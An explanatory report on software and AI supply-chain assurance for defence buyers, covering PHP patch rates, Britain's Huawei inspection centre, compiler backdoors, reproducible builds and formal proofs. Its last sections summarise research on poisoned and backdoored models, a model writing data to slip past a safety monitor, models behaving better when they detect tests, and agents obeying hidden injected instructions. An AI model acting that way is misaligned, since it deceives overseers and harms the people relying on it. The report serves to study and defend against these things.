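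One group of hackers, linked to China, did succeed against a target of military interest. They combined the PHP flaws with another exploit to take full control of firewalls, and two of the compromised systems belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government (Arghire (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*).

### A week later

The security company Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million computers on which it had seen vulnerable versions of PHP. By 27 October, 33.5% had a repaired version. The share was 26.2% in the United States and 3.8% in China, even as hackers linked to China were using the flaws against American firewalls.

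In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Chang Che treats a similar gap, in data from the company Censys, as a failure of central control. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Che argues that China learned to mobilise people to find and store flaws when flaws were scarce, but that AI has now made them plentiful. The advantage, on this view, now goes to whoever fixes flaws fastest, and the American mix of independent researchers and companies may be better at that.

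The argument about plenty is convincing, but the PHP figures only weakly support the argument about countries. The United States was below the worldwide average, which means many other countries must have done better than both it and China. Bitsight's figures do not show why China was slow.

Old software is a likely reason for China's slow repairs. The PHP project no longer repairs version 8.1 or earlier. Of the computers on supported versions, 68.6% had the repair within a week, compared with 6.4% of those on older ones. But old software can't fully explain China's 3.8% rate, because even if every Chinese machine in the sample ran an unsupported version, the expected rate would be 6.4%, based on the worldwide figure for those versions. Bitsight saw faster repairs where a hosting company managed PHP for its customers, and China may have fewer such arrangements. Some Linux suppliers also repair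 old versions without changing the version number, and a scan can miss those repairs.

The RMSV requires anyone who runs a network in China to fix known flaws promptly. If Bitsight's figure is even roughly right, that rule had little effect in the first week. An army can enforce such a rule more strictly than a ministry that oversees millions of website owners, because it can punish units that disobey. But the army still needs a fix and people to install it.

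### Does public code now help attackers?

AI tools make public code easier to attack, and a published repair also helps attackers find the flaw it removes. Attackers reading the PHP repairs would explain the surge of attempts after 21 October, though leaked details may also have helped them.

Public code also let Calif and Wiz look for the flaws without asking permission. The two teams found the same flaw within months of each other, so any agency that had been keeping it secret would no longer have been the only one to know of it. Closed code would have made the work somewhat less convenient for attackers, but also for both teams. Kim and colleagues' Windows experiment showed that closed code does not stop AI agents either, so whether secrecy is worthwhile still depends on the break-even condition in Anderson's model.

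PHP's developers kept their code public and released fixes for four versions at once. Making the code private would have achieved little, since anyone can keep the copies already on millions of computers. Only unpublished code, such as a drone's targeting software, can still be kept secret.

The gap between supported and abandoned versions of PHP is more useful to a buyer than the argument about openness. Defenders did fairly well with versions that were still being fixed and badly with those that weren't, although both are equally public.

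### Repair as the bottleneck

The day before the PHP repairs came out, the scanning company Modat found 4.4 million PHP services on the internet. About 79% of those with a known version ran one that the project no longer repairs, according to Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). Military equipment often stays in service for decades, so armies should expect a similar problem. If a radar or drone runs an abandoned version of some software, finding the next flaw faster helps little unless someone can also write the repair.

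According to InternetUA, Google's incident-response team reports that attackers now start trying to exploit a new flaw an average of seven days before the official fix is released. At that average, an army that tests each update for two weeks before installing it would be exposed for three weeks.

Security staff can face several emergencies at once. In the week of the PHP repairs, they also had to deal with an error at an Indian certificate authority, a body that vouches for the identity of websites, and a hacking campaign aligned with the Chinese state (Karlen (2026), in *Digging Through Internet Dumpster Fires*).

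Finding more flaws also lengthens the list of unrepaired ones, which Sistany considers more valuable to a spy than source code. If, to use invented numbers, a ministry's AI tools confirmed 100 flaws a week and its programmers could repair 40, the list would hold 3,120 open flaws in the ministry's own equipment after a year. The design of China's central databases creates the same risk, and Scott and colleagues already doubted in 2022 that the MIIT could handle the volume of reports its rules require.

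AI can write repairs too, and machine-checked proofs may eventually rule out some kinds of flaw. But somebody has to confirm that a repair doesn't break the drone's other functions, and then load it onto aircraft that may be at the front. The PHP developers knew about part of their problem for two years but lacked the specialists to fix it. A ministry that wants faster repairs could pay for such specialists, in open projects as well as its own, and maintain old versions for as long as its equipment uses them. It would need a budget and an accurate inventory, but not the right to hear about every flaw within 48 hours.

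## What access to source code has delivered

Britain has an unusually full public record of what a state gains when its specialists can read a supplier's source code and press the supplier to change it. The supplier was Huawei, which sold equipment to several of the country's phone and broadband companies. The equipment was civilian, but inspectors of a closed military product could likewise have to check a vast amount of code from a company they have reason to distrust.

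### The centre in Banbury

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved their programme of work. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018.

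They examined single products and, less often, whole networks as the phone companies had set them up. They aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. When they found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could give Huawei the details later so that British networks could protect themselves first, as happened in 2019.

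From 2014, an oversight board reported on the centre every year to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre, and found no major concerns. Their audit did not cover the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed.

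The inspectors and the manufacturer therefore answered to different authorities, whereas a ministry that owns its drone maker is in charge of both. But the NCSC had helped design the arrangement it was judging. It described the discovery of serious defects as a sign that the arrangement was working, which is partly fair, since an inspection that finds nothing is less useful.

### Reading the wrong code

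The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board reached the same conclusion in 2017, but its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered "only limited assurance". One of the main reasons was doubt about whether the code the inspectors had been reading was the code running on British networks.

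A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a device runs. The inspectors read source code, so they needed to show that it produced the binaries in use. They first tried in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's delivery team had been sending the centre only the parts of the source that covered features British companies had bought.

Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The inspectors had therefore worked from incomplete source code for about six years, including the years covered by the board's two favourable conclusions.

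Even with the full source, builds did not reliably produce the same binary twice. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some tools gave varying results, and two components with the same version number could differ significantly. By the end of 2018 the centre had matched one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but British companies could not install that version because it depended on other software versions they did not have.

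The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary, concluded that the tested source didn't correspond to the installed software and that much of the testing might therefore be irrelevant. That goes further than the board's finding, which was only that nobody could confirm the match. A binary can differ because of a date stamp or a backdoor, so an examiner has to trace each difference to its cause.

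### Seventy copies of OpenSSL

The inspectors compared an older version of the software for Huawei's 4G base station with a later one that was supposed to include the company's improvements. The older version contained 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. If someone found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every copy that contained it.

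The later version of Huawei's software had six complete copies of OpenSSL and 17 partial ones. It still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. OpenSSL is free and well maintained, but Huawei missed much of the benefit by not keeping up with the fixes.

Programs in the C language often copy data from one part of memory to another. Safe copying functions check that the data will fit, while unsafe ones don't, and an attacker can use the overflow to take control. Huawei's rules banned the unsafe functions. On one circuit board that handled traffic from outside, the inspectors counted:

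| Task | Calls to safe functions | Calls to unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

They made this count from the binary, so they could have done it without Huawei's source. Access to the source also let them see that some lines redefined a safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one. A programmer reading the rest of the code would have believed that the safe function's check was there. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some programmers were deliberately hiding poor code instead of fixing it.

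The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic, such as default passwords. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe they were "a result of Chinese state interference".

That judgement fits the evidence, since the faults were widespread and anyone could have exploited them. But Huawei's products could still have contained a backdoor. The bad engineering made deliberate tampering harder to rule out, because an attacker could have disguised a backdoor as another careless memory error, and an inspector would have had little reason to single it out among hundreds of real mistakes.

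### What pressure changed

Huawei responded to the criticism with a five-year programme, initially budgeted at $2 billion, to improve its software engineering. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* called the findings "vital input". The NCSC replied, in effect, that setting a budget did not amount to having a plan.

| Year of the work | Products examined | Builds matched to source | Old circuit boards dealt with | Board's judgement |
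|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | None | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 1 | None, and no credible plan | Limited assurance, "no material progress" |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | 17% | Limited assurance, "limited progress" |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | 52%, and another 23% out of support | Progress on specific problems, "no overall improvement" in quality |

The old boards ran another company's operating system, for which normal support ended in 2020. Huawei was slow to act, and repairs to the networks began only 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. The repairs took time, partly because technicians often had to visit the equipment. The 23% of boards whose supported life had ended no longer counted as outstanding work, but nobody had repaired them.

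The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) confirmed that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020. The centre examined fewer products that year, partly because of the pandemic.

Britain could get Huawei to fix specific faults but could not make it develop software carefully. In 2019, for example, the inspectors found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix included a command that switched off a whole layer of protective checks. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), this showed "a complete lack of security awareness".

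The centre also had to examine five versions of the 5G base station for four phone companies. Huawei said they belonged to a single worldwide product line, but the inspectors saw no evidence of this, so they could not rely on foreign examiners' findings. An open-source project with one public version would have let them share the work with foreign examiners.

American trade restrictions then made inspection harder. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company, including the centre, on its Entity List, which delayed some of the inspectors' tools. The centre had to move to a new company to keep working. Huawei also began replacing American parts, which gave the inspectors more unfamiliar hardware to examine. In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027, after the NCSC warned that the restrictions would prevent it from giving sufficient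 assurance about some products. As with Qihoo 360's reports to Microsoft, a measure meant to protect one country's security reduced the evidence available to an ally.

The public record stops there, although City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the centre's work continued after 2021 without a published report. Martin's (2026) *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* describes the government's August 2026 proposal for powers to exclude suppliers from other critical sectors, possibly without naming them. A secret ban may remove a dangerous product, but it gives outsiders no evidence about the product or its replacement.

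For a defence ministry, the most useful lesson from Banbury is probably the NCSC's remark that even limited assurance was possible only because the defects were "fairly well understood". Britain knew in detail how bad the equipment was and could arrange its networks to make the weak parts hard for an attacker to reach. A few dozen skilled people with source code achieved this without any state ownership.

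### A compiler that adds its own code

Even if the inspectors had received the complete source, read every line and found nothing wrong, they would still have depended on the compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson altered a C compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and, whenever it compiled that program, add a secret password that worked for any account. Anyone who read the login program's source would find no sign of this, but the change was still visible in the compiler's source.

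He therefore added a second trick. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous one, so Thompson made his compiler recognise its own source and insert both tricks into the result. He could then delete the tricks from the source. From that point, compiling the clean source produced a compiler that still contained both tricks and put a backdoor in the login program. No source file contained a trace of either trick.

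In 1974, Roger Schell and Paul Karger described a self-preserving trapdoor in a US Air Force study of the security of Multics, an operating system that the armed forces wanted to use for secret information. Ken Thompson later took the idea from their study.

Attackers have since used simpler versions. In 2015 many Chinese programmers got Apple's development kit from local file-sharing sites because the official download was slow. Someone had altered those copies to add spyware to every app they built, and infected apps, including a version of WeChat, passed Apple's checks. The SolarWinds intruders achieved a similar effect by swapping a source file during the build. Neither attack needed a compiler that could reinfect itself, which is harder to make because it has to keep recognising its own source as programmers change it.

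### Building the same program twice

A reproducible build defends against tampering on one company's build computers. The hard part is making every build of the same source identical. Many programs contain the date they were compiled, the name of the folder they were in, or a list of files in the order the disk returned them. Developers have to set these details to fixed values or remove them, and record the exact version of every tool. Independent builders then compile the same source and compare a short fingerprint of the result, called a hash. If one builder's computer has been infected, its hash will differ from the others'.

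Linking source code to its binary cannot detect bad source, such as Jia Tan's XZ Utils package. The HCSEC board warned that such a link "in no way confers an assurance" about quality or security.

It also fails if every builder uses the same infected compiler. In 2005 David Wheeler, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon contractor, published a remedy called diverse double-compiling. Suppose an army suspects compiler A, and has A's source code and an unrelated compiler, B.

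1. It compiles A's source with B. The result, X, should behave like A, although its machine instructions differ because B translates in its own way.
2. It uses X to compile A's source again and gets Y.
3. It compares Y with A. If A came from compiling its own source with itself, the two files should be identical, because X and A should translate the same source in the same way.

If A contained Thompson's tricks, Y would lack them and the files would differ. B can be slow or badly written, and can even contain a backdoor of its own, as long as it doesn't plant the same tricks in A.

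Wheeler tested the method on a small C compiler, a deliberately infected Lisp compiler, and GCC, which builds most of Linux. The method exposed the infection in the Lisp compiler. For GCC, he used Intel's compiler as B. His tests on the small compiler first turned up mismatches caused by ordinary bugs, so a mismatch calls for investigation but does not prove an attack.

### Where a second builder comes from

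Open projects find independent builders more easily because builders don't need anyone to grant them access. Before each release of Bitcoin Core, the main program for running the Bitcoin network, several contributors build it separately and publish signed hashes of their builds. They have a strong reason to, since a bad build could be used to steal a great deal of money.

By 2025 Debian's test systems could reproduce more than 90% of its packages. Researchers rebuilt old snapshots of the Nix package collection and found that the reproducible share rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023. In July 2025 Google started a service that rebuilds popular packages from npm, PyPI and the Rust registry and compares the results with the published files. But most users still install the finished program without checking whether anyone has rebuilt it.

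Another open project, Guix, has reduced the amount of software its builders must trust without checking. Since 2023 it has been able to build a modern compiler through a series of increasingly capable tools, starting from a 357-byte program that a person can check by hand. Builders must still trust the computer's hardware and the operating system on which the process runs.

A state can obtain source code and build tools and still fail to reproduce the software the supplier shipped. The British needed about seven years to get one matching build from Huawei, largely because the company's build process had never been repeatable. Before signing a contract, a ministry would do better to demand that its own laboratory rebuild the software successfully. It should also engage a second laboratory, preferably an ally's, so that the two can compare results.

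Independent compilers are scarcer than independent builders. GCC and Clang are both mature, public and separately written. A national compiler may add less variety than expected. Huawei's BiSheng, for instance, derives from LLVM, the same project as Clang. If a state approves only one compiler, its examiners have no second one to compare it against.

### The Orange Book

Many states rely on certificates so that each buyer does not have to repeat this work. The model for such schemes was the Orange Book, a set of criteria named for the color of its cover, which the US Department of Defense published in 1983. Its classes ran from D, for products that met none of the higher standards, to A1, the highest. A C2 system had to identify its users and record what they did. At first, government examiners evaluated products for free.

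Slow evaluation was a persistent problem. Microsoft began selling Windows NT 4.0 in the summer of 1996, but it did not receive its C2 rating until December 1999, two months before Windows 2000 replaced it. An earlier version, NT 3.5, had been rated more quickly, but only for a computer with no network connection, so the rating no longer applied once a buyer connected the computer to a network.

The highest class, A1, required a mathematical argument that the design was secure, and only a handful of products achieved it. The computer company DEC began work on an A1 system in 1981 and had a version running at test sites, but cancelled it in 1990, partly because it expected too few customers. The state did not buy enough of these systems to make meeting its standard worthwhile.

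The Common Criteria, an international scheme, later replaced the Orange Book. Under it, sellers generally choose and pay the laboratory that evaluates their products. Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth of seven levels in October 2002. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. This was consistent with the certificate, whose criteria assumed that users were not hostile and that attacks were "inadvertent or casual", but a buyer had to read the detailed terms to learn that.

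These schemes did improve some things by making sellers document their designs and include basic features such as audit logs. Xinchuang's certificates have the same problems with old versions and narrow criteria, and outsiders can learn much less about how its examiners reached their decisions.

### Proofs instead of inspections

The mathematical argument that A1 required can now cover the program itself as well as its design. In formal verification, someone writes down exactly what a program should do, then writes a proof that it does so for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or the proof, so an army could accept both from a stranger, a rival state or an AI model.

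The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, completed in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 435 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, verifying the 392 million lines that Cesarano and Monperrus traced upstream of AI projects would take about 900,000 person-years.

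Other researchers later proved that a compiled version of seL4 matches its C source, so users of that version need not trust the compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an alternative, CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that it translates code correctly. University of Utah researchers tested CompCert and other compilers with random programs and found more than 325 bugs in the others but no translation errors in CompCert's proved parts.

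The American military research agency DARPA tried seL4 on a Boeing helicopter drone. Professional attackers who started with control of one part of the drone's computer failed to reach the rest in six weeks. The test supports the modest claim that breaking into the camera software need not give an attacker the flight controls.

AI has sharply reduced the labour of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

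The team started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. At 10,000 inputs a second, a fuzz test would try about 315 billion in a year, less than a third of the 1.1 trillion possible five-byte inputs. The new proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes. Claude worked on the compiled program, so the proofs would not miss a memory error introduced by a faulty compiler.

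EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee for the 123 libraries covers only 239 specified entry points, and that a program that starts from one of them will exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Code never reached from those entry points remains unproved. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Many drones use ARM processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. If a real chip behaves differently from the model, the proof may not hold on it.

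A program can also satisfy "does not crash" while doing something harmful. Thompson's login program would have passed, since it accepted the secret password without any memory error. To rule out his backdoor, someone would have had to state and prove a stronger property, such as that nobody can log in without the account's password. seL4's proof is closer to this, because it compares the code with a full description of what the system should do. But people write those descriptions, and even a perfect proof won't catch a mistake or a deliberate gap in one.

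Open source made the project easier, since Anthropic and Theorem could take the libraries, patch them and prove properties of them without asking for access. Suppliers of closed software could offer proofs too. George Necula showed in the 1990s that a seller can deliver a compiled program with a proof that it is safe, which the buyer can check without seeing the source code. A ministry with purchasing power could demand such proofs from a drone maker, and would then learn more about memory errors than Britain's inspectors learned by reading Huawei's code.

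Such a proof could cover the software that decodes the camera's images and the software that runs the trained model. It could not show that the model recognises tanks, because nobody has written a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in a photograph.

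## Whether anyone can audit the AI model itself

The vision model on a small drone is a file of perhaps a few million numbers. An engineer can read them all and still not know whether the drone will recognise a tank, because no single number stands for a feature such as a gun barrel. The drone's software multiplies the brightness of each pixel by some of these numbers, adds up the results and feeds them into another round of multiplication. After many rounds, it produces the position of a box around an object and a label for it.

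During training, a program shows the model a labelled image, measures the error in its answer, and shifts every number in the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes down a rule for telling a tank from a tractor, so an inspector has no rule to read. A backdoor would be just as hard to see. Someone could train the model to recognise every tank except those with a certain painted mark, and the resulting file would look much like one without a backdoor.

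### Why retraining gives a different file

Reproducible builds expose tampering with ordinary code, but they don't work for trained models, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

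Real processors keep more digits, but their many parallel units don't always add numbers in the same order. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the resulting tiny differences compound over millions of training steps, and that a new driver can also change the results. Two runs of the same recipe therefore produce different models even when nobody has tampered with either.

A matching hash still shows that the army received the file the supplier released, but not how the supplier made it. If an attacker broke into the training computers and tampered with the model unnoticed, the supplier would sign it in good faith. An independent laboratory could not detect the tampering by retraining the model on clean computers and comparing the files, because they would differ even if there had been no attack.

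Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing how much of the process a buyer has to take on trust. Preparing the images and converting the finished model for the drone's chip can give identical results each time, so a laboratory can check those steps by repeating them. To check the training itself, the laboratory could retrain the model several times and see whether the supplier's version behaves like the retrained ones. Special hardware could also sign a record of what it ran. Neither method yet works for the largest training runs, but a drone's vision model is far smaller, and a ministry with the images and the training code could probably afford to train it ten times.

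### Four gaps in the AI supply chain

Cesarano and Monperrus found these problems by mapping the software behind AI systems in April 2026. They listed the jobs involved, from collecting data to running the finished model, and used a language model to propose open-source projects for each. They kept 48 projects that documents showed were in use. Of the 392 million lines of code they counted, 82.6 million belong to those projects. The rest, nearly four times as many, belong to the 11,508 packages those projects depend on. The true total is higher, because the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++, the main languages of OpenCV.

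The map points to four properties that AI systems lack. One is verifiability, the ability of an outsider to confirm that a model is what its supplier says it is. Rounding and unrecorded training conditions hinder this.

Versioning means being able to restore a combination of parts that worked. Ordinary software comes with a list of the versions it needs, but AI components also depend on each other in ways that no list records. A drone's vision model, for example, may depend on OpenCV resizing images in a particular way. If an update changes the resizing, the software still runs, but the drone may miss more tanks. Customers who use a model over the internet have even less control. On one test of recognising prime numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers could not go back to the earlier version.

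Observability means being able to notice a change in the model's performance and find its cause. A drone with a worse model still draws boxes around the objects it detects, so its operators may learn of the problem only from missed targets. To trace the cause, engineers would need a record of the exact model and settings that produced each result.

Traceability means being able to list everything a model came from and everything made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, but no software could list those models. An army that learned of poisoned images in a popular collection would have the same difficulty identifying which drones to ground.

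A state with power over its suppliers could do much to improve versioning, observability and traceability, because these depend heavily on records that suppliers could keep. Lugo and Davis recommend a list of components that also covers a model's training data and settings. Most buyers have no such list. According to RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, organisations that buy AI products can see little or none of the underlying data or weights, and Hugging Face alone hosted more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026.

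In 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code as soon as somebody loaded them. Ordinary scanners can catch this kind of attack because the harm is in code, but they have much less to look for when it comes from what the model has learned.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot access the training computers may still be able to tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning. Until recently, researchers usually measured an attack by the percentage of the data it required. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more than most attackers could supply.

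Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training text that is poisoned hardly matters to whether an attack succeeds. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. A successful attack made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

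Gibberish is easy to notice, and the biggest commercial models are much larger than these. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. But the pattern also held for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task. In that case, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise still refused, so tests without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor.

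Spot checks of the data are unlikely to help much. If 250 of ten million training images are poisoned and inspectors look at 10,000 chosen at random, they have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and they would also have to recognise it as poisoned.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well an automatic monitor, similar to one that Anthropic uses in production, recognises harmful training data. They had Claude write examples meant to pass the monitor and still leave a small test model misaligned, meaning that it behaves against its developers' intentions. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

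The game deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. An outside attacker would usually have to guess what a screening tool detects. A ministry that gave its tool to every supplier would remove that obstacle, although suppliers could then catch more of their own accidental mistakes.

### Data that is harmless until someone adds more

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a ministry could vet training data by approving datasets one at a time, as Xinchuang's examiners approve processors. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists mixed with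 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

They explain this roughly as follows. The model has to work out whether the German influence goes with the task of listing numbers or with the name:

1. In the 5,000 lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the data cannot separate them. Training tends to credit whichever feature is more prominent.
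2. Call the prominence of the task a and that of the name b. In a simple regression that prefers small adjustments, the name gets b²/(a² + b²) of the credit. If a is 3 and b is 1, that is a tenth.
3. The ordinary lists contain the task without the name or the German influence. They show that the task is not responsible, so nearly all the credit moves to the name.
4. In later conversation nobody asks for lists of numbers, and only the name's share of the credit has any effect.

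The values of a and b here are invented, and Clarke and colleagues offer the regression only as a possible explanation. Their results varied with the amount of data, and the effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. In one experiment on harmful behaviour, 6.7% of answers were misaligned without the trigger and 15.7% with it.

An experiment with handwritten digits is closer to the drone case. The team trained a small image classifier on data that included 500 digits with a white patch in the corner, all falsely labelled "7". The classifier then misread 9.8% of other patched digits as sevens. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits to the training data, the classifier misread 60.5% of the other patched digits as sevens but still read almost every unpatched digit correctly. An examiner who trained a test model on the suspicious images alone would have seen little of this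 effect.

A dataset certificate would therefore have to cover the exact mixture used in training. If one contractor supplies the pictures of tanks and another the pictures of tractors, somebody has to examine them together, and do so again whenever either contractor adds to its collection. This favours a single authority with access to all the data, whether a ministry or the company that trains the model.

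### What detectors find

Most research on finding hidden behaviour concerns language models, and much of it comes from the companies that make them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the team limited to ordinary queries failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and analysing the model's internal features worked best, although keyword searches helped only people who knew what to look for. The exercise was probably easier than a real case, because the goal came from a specific set of documents that an auditor could find.

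Queries can reveal harmful behaviour that a model does not hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI auditing tool examine five models. The auditors identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, which a hostile supplier would presumably provide.

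A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing tests, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind researchers. When Anthropic's specialists partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. Chinese models have begun to do the same. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that their awareness of being tested rose within a few months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

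The suppression required access to the model's internals. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, once aimed to explain the mechanism completely. The Google DeepMind team has since shifted to solving particular problems.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into text. It trains two models together. One describes a snapshot of the activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the words must carry information about the activity, but the training doesn't require them to describe it truthfully. AI auditors with this tool did better than others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without that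 model's training data. The team published the code and versions of the tool for popular open models, so a ministry could use it on one of those models after downloading it.

As of 3 December, Anthropic was already running monitors based on interpretability tools, but its interpretability team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey adds that the need for them is growing because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so an outside observer has less reasoning to read.

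An auditor with access to the training data can also calculate how each example would adjust the model's numbers and compare this with the adjustments from examples known to cause harm. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that examples with little in common on the surface can push a model in the same direction. It traced some loss of safety to innocent-looking material such as records of failed software commands. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used an AI forecaster to remove suspect examples from a public collection of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter. On the paper's multiple-choice test, training on the remaining examples added the least misalignment for all four models tested, though a simpler filter did equally well for one of them. Both methods can point to a cause that query tests would miss, but a low suspicion score does not show that a dataset is clean.

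Training code is easier to read than a model, but it can still hide sabotage. The April edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a test with 11 sabotaged AI research projects. Given a random sabotaged project and a random honest one, the best AI auditor rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with AI assistance did slightly worse than the AI auditor alone.

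A vision model produces no written reasoning, and tools for interpreting a language model's reasoning will not transfer to it easily. But it is quick to test. A ministry could paste thousands of marks onto thousands of images of tanks in a day and see which marks make the detection box disappear. This would find crude triggers such as the white patch, but would probably miss an unusual combination, like a particular camouflage pattern seen from one side at dusk.

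### Official tests of Chinese models

Governments have mostly tested other countries' models by giving them tasks. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models. One test hid malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working on. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

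In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2%.

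The two evaluations measure different things. Kimi K3's low score means it was less useful to a hacker, which may reassure some buyers. DeepSeek's results matter directly to an army, because an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a captured document is a vulnerability regardless of who made it.

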